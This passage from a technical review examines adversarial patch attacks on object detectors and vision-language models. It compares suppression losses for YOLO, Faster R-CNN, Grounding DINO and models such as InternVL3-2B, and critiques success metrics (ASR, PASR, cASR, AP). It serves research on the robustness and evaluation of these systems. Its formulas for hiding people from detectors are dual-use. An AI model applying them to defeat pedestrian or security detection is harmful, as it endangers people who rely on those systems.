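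Later attacks have mostly minimised the highest objectness score, a loss that *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) finds has been widely adopted. *AdvART* (2023), which attacks person detectors with patches that resemble art, instead minimises the product of the objectness and class scores.

### One box at a time, or all of them

Because all these losses take a maximum, only one box in each photo contributes a gradient to the patch. Suppose a person has three candidate boxes that overlap heavily, with scores of 0.82, 0.64 and 0.11, and the detector's threshold is 0.5. On the clean photo, the detector discards the third box for its low score and deletes the second as a duplicate of the first. For simplicity, suppose each update lowers the score of the highest-scoring box by 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged.

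| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Person reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.11 | yes, by box 1 |
| After round 1 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.11 | yes, by box 2 |
| After round 2 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.11 | yes, by box 1 |
| After round 3 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.11 | no |

The first round lowers box 1's score by a quarter, but the detector still finds the person because box 2 is no longer a duplicate of a higher-scoring box. A loss that covered every box above the threshold would lower the scores of boxes 1 and 2 together and finish in two rounds. Real boxes are less independent than these because overlapping boxes depend on many of the same pixels. An update aimed at one box therefore usually lowers its neighbours' scores too, though it can raise one of them.

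*You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) also argues against using only the maximum score, because the top-scoring box changes more often during training than the set of boxes that count as detections. It therefore attacks the whole set and weights each box by its IoU with the true box, assuming that the closest boxes are the most likely to be correct. *DOEPatch* (2023) builds its loss from every "person" candidate above a set threshold. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) penalises every objectness score above −1. This is a raw score, before the detector converts it to the range from 0 to 1, and −1 corresponds to about 0.27 under the usual logistic function. A box therefore still contributes to the loss after it drops below a threshold of 0.5, which leaves some margin for photos where the patch works less well.

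The usual argument for using the maximum is speed. *AdvART* restricts its loss to the top box to make iterations faster, and *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* says that averaging over boxes takes much more computation. Compared with a simple sum of scores, the saving is probably small, because the detector computes all the scores anyway and one backward pass gives the gradient of either a sum or a maximum. Losses that also need the IoU of every box require more computation.

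The top-scoring box may also be in the wrong place, in which case suppressing it does little to hide the person. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DePatch*, choose the box with the highest value of

$$s_k = w\cdot IoU_k + obj_k$$

with $w=3$, and then minimise that box's objectness. A box with an IoU of 0.8 and an objectness of 0.6 gets a value of 3.0, while a box with an IoU of 0.3 and an objectness of 0.9 gets 1.8, so the attack goes after the first. On the Inria test photos, with random rotation and colour changes, average precision was 20.06% with this loss and 24.76% without it, where lower is better for the attacker. When the team also hid 30% of the patch, the figures were 45.90% and 51.77%. These gains of five or six points are plausible but small enough to need repeated training runs.

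*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* points out that DePatch uses IoU only to choose a box and never tries to lower it. *Daedalus* (2019) does change the boxes, in order to defeat non-maximum suppression. It pushes the confidence of many boxes towards 1 and reduces their overlap, in one version by shrinking them. Non-maximum suppression keeps boxes that don't overlap as separate detections, so the detector's output fills with false objects.

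### Two ways to blank out a whole scene

The attacks so far are aimed at the person who carries the patch. To make a detector miss everything in view, Liu and colleagues turned the detector's own training loss against it. The targeted form of DPatch solves

$$\hat{P}_t=\arg\min_P\; \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[L(A(x,s,P);\,y_t,B_t)\big]$$

where $A$ pastes the patch $P$ into photo $x$ with a shift $s$, $L$ is the training loss, $y_t$ is the class the attacker wants, and $B_t$ is the box that the patch itself occupies. The loss normally compares the detector's output with a list of the true objects in the photo. Liu and colleagues replaced this list with a single entry, for example a "person" 40 pixels square in the top left corner. The real pedestrian and the real car now count as background, and the loss is lowest when the detector reports the patch and nothing else.

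Liu and colleagues describe the untargeted form of DPatch in two ways that don't agree. Their equation maximises the loss on the true labels and boxes, but in describing the training they again treat the patch's box as the only true object, with a class label of 0. Anyone reimplementing DPatch has to choose between the two, and the choice matters a great deal. Lee and Kolter implemented the second version and compared it with their own attack, which maximises the training loss on the true boxes and is therefore close to Liu and colleagues' equation.

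Lee and Kolter suspect that labelling the patch as the only true object does little to make the optimiser suppress detections of other objects. In YOLO, the cell responsible for the patch dominates the loss. Once the detector recognises the patch, each real object it still detects may add some objectness loss, but no box or class loss.

The size of the remaining penalty depends on the implementation. Suppose the code uses cross-entropy and averages the objectness term over all 10,647 candidate boxes of YOLOv3. Three real objects that the detector still reports with an objectness of 0.9 would then add about 0.0006 to the loss. If the detector gives the patch its intended class with a probability of 0.5, that adds 0.69, about a thousand times as much. Nearly all of the optimisation would then go towards making the patch more recognisable.

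Lee and Kolter's experiments fit this account. With their version of DPatch, YOLOv3 often detected the patch with high confidence and still detected the other objects. But they did not vary the parts of the loss one at a time, and the same loss suppressed most detections when they allowed pixel values outside the valid range. The loss therefore seems to be a weak objective, though extreme colours can compensate for its weakness.

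Every cell that overlaps a true box contributes to Lee and Kolter's loss, which they say rises most when the detector misses all the objects. The loss also rises when the detector draws a box badly or gives it the wrong class, so a patch can increase the loss without hiding anything. *Suppress with a Patch* avoids this by splitting the detector's loss into classification, localisation and confidence, and attacking only the objectness scores, taken from every detection in every output layer.

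### Four targets in Faster R-CNN

A two-stage detector has more outputs to attack than a one-stage detector. An attack on Faster R-CNN can target the proposal network's objectness scores or boxes, or the second stage's class probabilities or refined boxes.

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked only the class probabilities. They altered the whole red area of a stop sign so that Faster R-CNN would report something else, such as a person. Their loss is

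$$\arg\min_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L_{F_i}\big(M_t(x'),\,y'\big)\Big] + c\,\lVert \tanh(x')-x_o\rVert_2^2$$

Here $M_t$ places the altered sign on a background photo $x$ with a random transformation $t$. The proposal network returns $m$ regions, and $L_{F_i}$ is the classification loss in region $i$ for the wrong class $y'$. Averaging the loss over all $m$ regions pushes every proposal towards "person". The last term keeps the sign close to the original $x_o$, and the tanh function keeps pixel values in the valid range without clipping.

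Faster R-CNN prunes its proposals with non-maximum suppression, whose keep-or-delete decisions have no usable derivative. Chen and colleagues worked around this by splitting each iteration in two. They first ran the proposal network and recorded the regions that survived pruning. They then treated those regions as constants, computed the loss in the second stage and backpropagated the gradient to the sign. In the next iteration, they recomputed the regions using the altered sign. They found this approximation good enough, but it means that the attack does not optimize the sign to stop the network from proposing it.

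The weight $c$ mattered a great deal. For the "person" attack, Chen and colleagues made one sign with $c=0.005$ and a less conspicuous one with $c=0.01$. Faster R-CNN classified the first as a person in 13 of 15 indoor photos and the second in 2 of 15. They chose $c$ by hand for each target class, so a team applying the method to another class has no formula for choosing it.

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, attacked all four outputs. Their camouflage covers up to eight regions of a person's clothing and accessories, more than a single patch would. The loss for the first stage is

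$$L_{rpn} = \mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\,\mathcal{L}(s_i,\,y^t) + s_i\,\lVert \vec{d}_i-\Delta\vec{d}_i\rVert_1\,\big]$$

where $s_i$ is the objectness score of proposal $i$ and $y^t$ is the score for background, so the first part pulls every proposal towards "nothing here". In the second part, $\vec{d}_i$ holds the coordinates of the proposal and $\Delta\vec{d}_i$ is a preset wrong value that shifts and distorts it. The factor $s_i$ makes this distortion count most for the proposals that the network is surest about.

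Two further losses attack the second stage. $L_{cls}$ lowers the probability of "person" and raises that of a chosen wrong class, such as "dog", while $L_{reg}$ pulls the refined boxes towards a preset wrong offset. For the first 100 iterations, Huang and colleagues minimised $L_{rpn}$ and a smoothness term, to cut the number of good proposals. After that they minimised

$$L_{rpn}+\lambda_1 L_{cls}+\lambda_2 L_{reg}+L_{tv}$$

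for up to 2,000 iterations in all, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights and $L_{tv}$ is the smoothness term.

To test whether attacking both stages helps, they dressed virtual people in the patterns and rendered them in 20 scenes, from 18 cameras and under three levels of light. They also compared patterns trained with and without random deformations that mimic stretched cloth. The table gives the share of images in which Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone still recognised the person.

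| Attack | Standing | Walking | Sitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, with deformations | 7% | 4% | 46% |
| Classifier only, with deformations | 18% | 6% | 54% |
| Both stages, without deformations | 66% | 33% | 76% |
| Classifier only, without deformations | 70% | 39% | 78% |

The last row is their version of ShapeShifter. Without a pattern, the detector recognised the person in at least 95% of images in every pose. Attacking both stages beat attacking the classifier alone in every like-for-like comparison, by 2 to 11 points. With a ResNet-101 backbone and deformations, the lead was 9 to 19 points. With VGG-16, adding the deformations improved the attack on both stages by 29 to 59 points.

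For standing people, Huang and colleagues' classifier-only attack with deformations cut recognition from 98% to 18%, far more than their attack on both stages did without deformations. These figures don't support their claim that misleading the classifier alone cannot produce satisfying results because there are too many proposals to attack at once. A team that reimplemented the full loss but left out the deformations would get a much weaker result and might wrongly blame the loss.

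*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* tracked four components of the loss during patch training. The second-stage classification loss rose the most. The objectness loss also rose substantially, but for most models it was about a third as large. The proposal network's box loss hardly changed. The second stage's box loss fell, possibly because it counts only proposals that overlap a true object, so a patch that reduces the number of good proposals also removes terms from it. These results suggest that a patch can degrade detection mainly by disrupting classification and objectness, whereas Liu and colleagues had argued that an attack must disrupt classes and boxes together.

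### Do more proposals make a detector harder to evade?

Chen and colleagues call Faster R-CNN "much harder to attack" than an image classifier, because several proposals of different sizes cover each object and the attacker has to mislead all of them. Cheng and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why their patches transferred well within the YOLO family but less well to Faster R-CNN and its relatives. They reason that those detectors produce more boxes and so have more chances of making a correct prediction.

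YOLOv3, a single-stage detector, predicts 10,647 boxes, three for each cell in grids of 13, 26 and 52 cells a side. Faster R-CNN starts with about twice as many anchors, but only about 300 proposals reach its second stage.

The argument also assumes that boxes survive the attack independently. Suppose ten proposals cover a pedestrian, and each has a 10% chance of surviving. At least one would survive 65% of the time if the chances were independent, but only 10% of the time if all ten always survived or failed together. Proposals on the same person contain the same patch and share most of their features, so the true figure should lie between these, and extra proposals add less protection than they would if they were independent.

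Cheng and colleagues' own results test this directly, because they also trained patches against each detector separately. Each detector's average precision started at about 100%, since they used its own confident detections on clean photos as the true boxes. DePatch reduced YOLOv2 to 20.06%, Faster R-CNN to 22.88% and YOLOv5 to 40.32%. A second version of the patch, designed to repeat across a whole garment, reduced them to 24.64%, 28.76% and 35.76%. Faster R-CNN was only slightly harder to evade than YOLOv2 and clearly easier than YOLOv5. It was also easier to evade than the single-stage YOLOv5 in the transfer test that the argument was meant to explain, where a patch trained on YOLOv2 left Faster R-CNN at 55.00% and YOLOv5 at 60.41%.

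Xu and colleagues' T-shirt attack, however, succeeded less often against Faster R-CNN than against YOLOv2. But the two detectors also differ in their backbones and training, and neither team varied the number of proposals while holding the rest fixed. On these figures, the number of boxes is a poor guide to how well a detector resists a patch trained against it. The proposals clearly complicate the design of the attack, since the loss has to cover many regions and work around the pruning step.

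### Text matching and written boxes

The choice between objectness and class score has disappeared from many current detectors. YOLO11 and the transformer RT-DETRv2 have no separate objectness score, only a confidence for each class. Other models take the name of the object as text. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* trained patches to hide people from eleven models of three kinds, with a different suppression loss for each kind:

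$$L_s=\begin{cases}\max_k z_k & \text{closed-set detector}\\[2pt] \max_k \text{sim}(r_k,t) & \text{open-vocabulary detector}\\[2pt] \log p_\theta(b\mid q) & \text{vision-language model}\end{cases}$$

A closed-set detector recognises a fixed list of classes, and $z_k$ is its "person" confidence for candidate $k$. The attack minimises the largest $z_k$, which is the closest equivalent of the loss that Thys and colleagues used. The worked example with three boxes applies unchanged.

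An open-vocabulary detector, such as Grounding DINO, can look for anything the user types. It turns the word "person" into a vector $t$ and each candidate region into a vector $r_k$, then reports the regions whose vectors are similar enough to $t$. The paper uses a threshold of 0.3 for these detectors, compared with 0.5 for the closed-set ones. The patch has to lower the similarity of every region on the wearer below that threshold. As when a patch lowers YOLOv2's class score, the detector can still recognise that an object of some kind is there.

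A vision-language model writes its answer in units called tokens. Some of these models put a special token before each box, and the loss is the log of the probability that the model writes this token, $b$, in response to the prompt $q$. The team had each model choose its most probable token at every step, so there was no confidence threshold. The patch only has to make some other token more probable than $b$ to remove the box. The loss also depends on the wording of $q$, and rephrasing the prompt cut the failure rate of one such model, InternVL3-2B, by as much as half.

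Three other vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL-2B, have no box-opening token and write coordinates as ordinary text. They tend to write coordinates even when they can't find the person, so the attack could move the box but hardly ever delete it. They were the least affected vision-language models in the study. The study tested only suppression, so their lower failure rates may partly reflect a loss that suits them badly. A loss that pushed the written coordinates towards a wrong position, as Huang and colleagues' loss did with Faster R-CNN's boxes, might work better.

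## How attack success is measured, and how the measure changes the result

Two teams can paste the same patch into the same photos, run the same detector, get identical boxes and still publish different success rates. Take an invented set of five photos with ten people in them, all of whom the detector found before the attack. With a patch on every person, it returns these boxes:

- Photo A shows one person, and the detector draws no box.
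- Photo B shows one person. The only box covers the upper body and has an IoU of 0.4.
- Photo C shows three people standing well apart. Two have correct boxes, and no box touches the third.
- Photo D shows three people, all with correct boxes.
- Photo E shows two people. One has a correct box. The other has a box on the head and another on the legs, both with an IoU below 0.5.

| What counts as a success | Count | Success rate |
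|---|---|---|
| A person without a correct box (IoU of at least 0.5) | 4 of 10 people | 40% |
| A person whom no box touches | 2 of 10 people | 20% |
| A photo with at least one person without a correct box | 4 of 5 photos | 80% |
| A photo with at least one person whom no box touches | 2 of 5 photos | 40% |
| A photo with no box at all | 1 of 5 photos | 20% |

The first row is the usual ASR per object. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* writes it as $1-TP/N$, where $N$ is the number of true objects and $TP$ is the number of those with a correct box. Eykholt and colleagues' count of video frames is closest to the last row. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, attacked roadside cameras with printed clothing. In their filmed tests, a detection fails if it has the wrong class, a confidence of 0.5 or less, or an IoU of 0.5 or less.

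The success rate also depends on which list of objects is treated as correct. Suppose human labellers mark 100 people in a set of photos, and the detector finds 90 of them without the patch and 45 with it. The attack succeeds on 55% of people if the human labels are the reference, but that figure includes the 10 people the detector missed without the patch. The rate is 50% if the reference is the detector's own output on the clean photos, which Thys and colleagues used in their tests.

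In video, a per-frame success rate also does not show how the failures are spread over time. The rate is 50% whether a detector misses a pedestrian in every other frame of a 30-frame clip or in 15 frames in a row. But a tracker, which links detections from one frame to the next, can bridge a single-frame gap much more easily than a 15-frame one. *AdvSerial* therefore also reports the longest run of lost frames. Against the tracker QDTrack, its pattern raised the success rate from 14.62% to 29.23%, but the longest run stayed at 13 frames. Against DeepSORT, which relies more on the detector, the success rate rose from 7.69% to 56.72% and the longest run from 10 frames to 74.

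### Average precision, step by step

Average precision needs no confidence threshold, because it scores the detector's whole ranked list of boxes. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes the calculation. The evaluator assigns each box to the true object it overlaps most, if their IoU is above 0.5. The highest-scoring box for each object counts as correct, and all other boxes, including duplicates, count as false positives. The evaluator then goes down the list from the highest score, recalculating precision and recall after each box.

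Suppose a test set contains five pedestrians, and the detector returns six boxes:

| Rank | Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.70 | yes | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.60 | no | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.50 | yes | 0.67 | 0.8 |

Precision goes up and down along the list, so the next step smooths it. At each level of recall $r$, the interpolated precision $P(r)$ is the highest precision that the detector reaches at that recall or any higher one. Here it is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.4, 0.75 up to 0.6, 0.67 up to 0.8, and zero beyond that, because the detector never finds the fifth pedestrian. AP is the area under this staircase:

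$$AP = 0.4\times 1.00 + 0.2\times 0.75 + 0.2\times 0.67 \approx 68.3\%$$

Pascal VOC, a detection contest and dataset with 20 object categories, used a rougher method in 2007. It sampled the staircase at eleven levels of recall and took the mean, a formula that *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) gives as

$$AP_{11}=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{r\in\{0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,1.0\}} P(r)$$

For the five pedestrians, five of the samples are 1.00, two are 0.75, two are 0.67 and two are zero, so the score is 71.2%. According to *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022), the contest has changed its method since 2010 and now uses every point on the curve.

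The two versions differ most when an attack has nearly wiped out a class. Suppose the photos contain 50 buses, and the detector's top-ranked "bus" box is correct but all the others are wrong. Recall never exceeds 0.02. The sample at $r=0$ takes the highest precision at any recall, which is 1, and the other ten samples are zero. The 11-point score is therefore 1/11, or 9.09%, while the area under the precision-recall curve is 2%. With 500 buses, the area would shrink to 0.2%, but the 11-point score would still be 9.09%. This matters when interpreting the class-by-class scores in the DPatch paper.

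AP can also stay the same when an attack works. Suppose a patch multiplies every score in the table by 0.4. The order of the boxes doesn't change, so AP is still 68.3% if the evaluator keeps low-scoring boxes in the list. But the highest score is now 0.38, so a user with a threshold of 0.5 sees no pedestrians, and every pedestrian counts as missed.

Conversely, AP can fall even though the detector still finds the same four pedestrians. If the patch leaves the six boxes unchanged but adds one false "person" box with a score of 0.99, AP falls from 68.3% to 50.1%.

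### When the detector still draws a box on the person

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, published in August 2025, argues that both mAP and ASR exaggerate the danger of patches to self-driving cars, because a car would still slow down or stop for some boxes that these metrics don't count as detections. Some patches break a person's box into several smaller ones (photo E), and others shrink it to part of the body (photo B). In both cases no box reaches an IoU of 0.5, so the person counts as missed. For mAP, these boxes also count as false positives, which lowers the score further.

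It proposes a stricter measure, the practical attack success rate (PASR). A person $i$ with true box $g_i$ counts as hidden only if no predicted box $d_j$ touches that box, and a photo counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden:

$$A_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } IoU(g_i,d_j)=0 \text{ for every } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad PASR=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i A_i^{(t)}$$

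$T$ is the number of photos in which the detector finds at least one person before the attack. PASR is the fourth row in the table of five photos.

The choice of measure can change which attack appears to be best. The paper that introduced the P³A attack tested several patches trained on YOLOv2 against Faster R-CNN and averaged the results over eight datasets. The patches included its own and one from T-SEA, a 2023 attack designed to transfer between detectors.

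| Patch | mAP (lower is stronger) | ASR | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.50% | 17.04% | 23.07% |
| Thys and colleagues | 74.70% | 24.37% | 31.56% |
| Xu and colleagues | 62.86% | 36.50% | 44.91% |
| T-SEA | 53.39% | 32.41% | 26.03% |
| P³A | 27.00% | 52.55% | 47.46% |

T-SEA comes second in this group by mAP, but by PASR it is only three points better than random noise and well behind the older patches of Thys and Xu. In one comparison, the paper's own method, P³A, did better than T-SEA by ASR (54.59% against 41.42%) but worse by PASR (17.36% against 23.27%). For that comparison, the team trained on YOLOv4 and tested on the Inria photos with seven other detectors.

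The table also shows a weakness in PASR, which is supposed to correct an overestimate but gives random noise a higher success rate than ASR does. The same is true for seven of the eight detectors in that comparison. This is probably because PASR is stricter about what counts as hidden but counts a photo as a success if even one person in it is hidden. If a patch hides each person 10% of the time, independently of the others, it succeeds in 10% of photos with one person and 41% of photos with five. Counting success per person, with the same no-overlap rule, would have tested the paper's objection more cleanly.

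The no-overlap rule can also understate an attack's success. In a crowd, the correct box around one person often overlaps the person behind, who then counts as detected even if the detector missed them.

The paper defends PASR on the grounds that missing a single pedestrian can be fatal. It cites the US standard for automatic emergency braking, which it describes as requiring a 100% pass rate in a mandated test. This is a good reason to care about individual misses, but it does not show that a car will brake for any box that touches a pedestrian. The paper's road test filmed a pedestrian with a phone from a moving car and did not involve a braking system.

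How much ASR exaggerates a patch's effect depends on the detector. *AdvSerial* measured the patch by Thys and colleagues at several IoU thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 lets most partial boxes count as detections. Against YOLOv2, this reduced the patch's success rate only from 52.57% to 52.38%, so in nearly all its successes the detector either missed the person completely or drew a box that barely overlapped them. Against Faster R-CNN, the rate fell from 25.71% to 20.95%, so about a fifth of the successes at the 0.5 threshold were partial boxes.

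### Control patches and the IoU threshold

Those figures come from a test that also included plain white, plain grey and random-noise patterns. *AdvSerial* took the patches that earlier authors released, rendered them onto the clothes of 3D pedestrians in roadside scenes, and kept the patterned area the same on each. This table gives the success rates against YOLOv2.

| Pattern | IoU 0.1 | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.7 | IoU 0.9 |
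|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14.29% | 16.95% | 42.29% | 98.86% |
| Grey | 12.76% | 13.33% | 31.43% | 97.52% |
| Random noise | 14.29% | 14.29% | 28.00% | 96.76% |
| Thys and colleagues | 52.38% | 52.57% | 58.10% | 96.76% |
| *AdvSerial* | 89.71% | 89.71% | 91.81% | 99.43% |

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, grey clothing counts as a successful attack in 13.33% of cases and the patch by Thys and colleagues in 52.57%, so about 39 percentage points of the patch's success rate come from its optimised pattern. At 0.9, grey clothing succeeds in 97.52% of cases and the patch in 96.76%, because YOLOv2 rarely draws a box accurate enough to meet that threshold, whatever the person is wearing. A paper that used the stricter threshold and left out the grey-clothing control could report a 97% success rate for an attack that did no better than grey clothing.

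Faster R-CNN draws tighter boxes, so an IoU threshold of 0.9 still separates the patterns somewhat. At that threshold, the detector fails in 69.90% of cases with the grey pattern and in 88.95% with the patch by Thys and colleagues. No single threshold is therefore equally fair to every detector, and a control has to use the same detector and threshold as the attack.

The choice of control also changes the measured effect. At an IoU of 0.7, Thys and colleagues' patch outperforms white clothing by 16 points but random noise by 30 points. White clothing may itself confuse the detector, for example by blending into a bright background. Reporting only the most favourable control can nearly double a patch's apparent effect.

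The paper's description of the test is not entirely reliable. It says the controls stay below 15% at thresholds up to 0.5, but white clothing reaches 16.95% against YOLOv2. It also says each pattern was tested on 3,696 images, but no whole number of images out of 3,696 gives the reported 13.33%. All the percentages in the table above fit 525 images, a figure that appears elsewhere in the paper. With 525 images, chance could shift a rate near 50% by about four points in either direction. The 39-point gap between the patch and grey clothing is much larger than that, but the patches by Thys and colleagues (52.57%) and Xu and colleagues (50.48%) are too close to distinguish.

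### Three ways to correct for failures that the pattern did not cause

Once a team has a control, it still has to decide how to use it. The obvious way is to subtract the control's failure rate from the attack's. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, published in October 2026, argues that subtraction can understate the attack, and proposes a conditional attack success rate (cASR) instead. It keeps only the images in which the model still finds the person behind a grey square of the same size, and asks how often the adversarial patch defeats the model on those:

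$$cASR=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G} f_i$$

$G$ is the set of images in which at least one box still reaches the IoU threshold with the grey square in place. For each image $i$ in $G$, $f_i$ is 1 if no box reaches the threshold when the adversarial patch replaces the square, and 0 otherwise.

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, use another correction in their study of how a fixed patch performs as the camera moves. Detectors miss some objects from difficult angles even without a patch, so they report the attack gain

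$$AG(\mathcal{B})=ASR_{adv}(\mathcal{B})-ASR_{benign}(\mathcal{B})$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is a group of similar views, such as those from a certain distance and angle. $ASR_{adv}$ is the share of those views in which the detector fails with the patch in the scene, and $ASR_{benign}$ is the share in which it fails without it.

Suppose a detector runs on 100 images, each showing one person. It misses 10 people without a patch, 25 with a grey square, and 65 with the adversarial patch. Those 65 include 45 of the 75 people it detected with the grey square and 20 of the 25 it missed.

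| Measure | Calculation | Result | Result if the patch hid everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ASR | 65 / 100 | 65% | 100% |
| Conditional ASR | 45 / 75 | 60% | 100% |
| Attack gain | 65 − 10 | 55 points | 90 points |
| ASR minus grey control | 65 − 25 | 40 points | 75 points |

The last column shows the objection to subtraction. Even a perfect patch could score no more than 75 points here, because the grey square alone accounts for the other 25. But subtraction is a sensible way to measure how many more people out of 100 the attacker hides by wearing the printed pattern instead of a grey square. Conditional ASR measures how often the pattern works when a grey square would not have been enough.

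Attack gain has a similar upper limit, which varies with the view. If a detector misses a distant sign 80% of the time without a patch, the gain at that distance can't exceed 20 points. A falling gain may therefore mean that the patch has stopped working or that the detector was already missing most of the objects without it. Attack gain also includes the effect of occlusion, because it compares a patched object with an uncovered one.

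Without per-image results, readers usually can't convert an older result into a conditional attack success rate (cASR). For Thys and colleagues' patch in the *AdvSerial* test, the cASR could be from 45% to 61%, depending on how many of the images where detection fails with grey clothing also fail with the patch.

A drawback of conditional ASR is that it scores each model on a different set of images. The paper also tested its patches on 999 street photos from Waymo, a self-driving company. With the grey square in place, the vision-language model InternVL3-2B found the person in only 305 photos, so its score covers fewer than a third of them, and probably the easier ones. Without the square, it found even fewer people, about 276. The square may sometimes have helped the model locate the person, in which case it is not a neutral control.

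### Eleven models under one measure

The main test used 331 photos, each with exactly one person, and a separate white-box patch for each of eleven models. The patch's side was half the shorter side of the person's box. The paper sorted failures into three types: the model drew no box, drew a box that matched the patch with an IoU of at least 0.5, or drew a box that matched neither the patch nor the person.

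| Model | cASR | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| YOLO26s | 65.3% | 62.2% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 63.6% | 49.4% | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9% | 53.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Grounding DINO Base | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
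| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% |
| YOLO-World | 18.2% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 9.1% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% |

The failure rates range from 9.2% to 78.3%, and the ranges for detectors and vision-language models overlap. The team pasted every patch into the photos with software and never printed one, despite the word "physical" in the paper's title. The results therefore cover digital attacks by someone with full access to the model.

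The mix of photos affects the scores. InternVL3-2B failed on 41.5% of the photos from Pascal VOC, 59.2% of those from COCO and 100% of those from a third dataset of people in patterned T-shirts. The T-shirt set contributed only 41 of the 331 photos, and a larger share would have raised the model's overall failure rate.

The confidence threshold affects them even more. With the same patches and photos, Grounding DINO Base had a failure rate of 3.6% at a threshold of 0.1, 22.5% at 0.2, 54.9% at 0.3 and 77.4% at 0.4. Its patch evidently lowers the score of the person's box to between 0.1 and 0.4 in most photos, without removing the box. The failure rate of YOLO11s rose much less, from 67.2% at 0.1 to 83.8% at 0.7. The threshold also changes which model looks more robust. Grounding DINO Tiny failed less often than YOLO-World at 0.1 (4.5% against 11.1%) but far more often at 0.3 (63.6% against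 18.2%).

A low threshold also lets through more false boxes, however, so it does not make a detector safe. This test does not penalise those boxes, because any reported box that matches the person counts as a detection. A security team that lowered its threshold to defeat the patch would have to deal with the extra false alarms.

Raising the IoU threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had little effect on models that usually fail by drawing no box. The attack success rate rose from 57.7% to 62.8% on InternVL3-2B, but from 20.1% to 95.6% on Qwen3-VL-2B, which always drew a box. Some of the increase on Qwen3-VL-2B may be unrelated to the adversarial pattern. At 0.9, even a slight shift of the box counts as a failure, and replacing the grey square with any other picture could cause such a shift. Testing a second neutral patch, such as a white square, would show how much of the 95.6% is due to these shifts.

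The patches also caused different types of failure on unfamiliar scenes. On the Waymo photos, InternVL3-2B's overall failure rate fell from 57.7% to 35.4%, but misplaced boxes rose from 1.0% to 29.5% and missing boxes fell from 56.7% to 4.6%. Grounding DINO Tiny's overall rate stayed about the same, at 62.1%, but its missing boxes fell from 49.4% to 8.8%. YOLO11s and RT-DETRv2 failed more often, and most of their failures were still missing boxes.

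The paper treats misplaced boxes as more dangerous than missing ones, because a system that receives no box can detect the failure. This holds in the test, where every photo contains a person, but on a real street a detector that misses a pedestrian gives the same output as one pointed at an empty pavement.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* applies nearly the opposite standard. Under PASR, an attack fails if any box touches the person. A box on the patch always touches the wearer, and many of the boxes "elsewhere" probably do too, because that category includes a box that covers the person's upper body with an IoU of 0.45.

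Which view is right depends on how the rest of the system uses the box. If a car brakes for anything in its path, a small box on the pedestrian's chest may be enough to make it stop. If the car estimates distance from the height of the box, the same box could be disastrous, because it would make the pedestrian seem farther away. On a person whose box is 2.5 times as tall as it is wide, the patch is a fifth of the person's height. A box drawn tightly around the patch would make someone 8 metres away appear 40 metres away.

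## The DPatch result and its reimplementation

In 2018, Liu and colleagues reported that DPatch, a 40-by-40-pixel patch in the top left corner of a photo, could make a detector miss nearly everything else in the photo. They claimed that it cut mAP on Pascal VOC 2007 from 75.10% to below 1% for Faster R-CNN and from 65.7% to below 1% for YOLO. Patches trained on one detector also seemed to work on the other. Two teams reimplemented the attack, in 2019 and 2022, and found a much weaker effect once they restricted the patch to colours that an image can contain.

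### Adding up the class scores

The paper reports an AP score for each of the 20 object classes, so readers can check its averages. The last column of this table is recalculated from those scores and does not appear in the paper.

| Detector tested | Patch | Printed mAP | Mean of the 20 class scores (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | None | 75.10% | 75.33% |
| Faster R-CNN | Untargeted | 2.90% | 2.90% |
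| Faster R-CNN | Targeted ("tv") | 0.98% | 1.44% |
| Faster R-CNN | Trained on YOLO | 1.72% | 1.72% |
| YOLO | None | 65.70% | 65.67% |
| YOLO | Untargeted | 0.00% | 3.40% |
| YOLO | Targeted | 1.85% | 1.85% |
| YOLO | Trained on Faster R-CNN | 0.02% | 0.02% |

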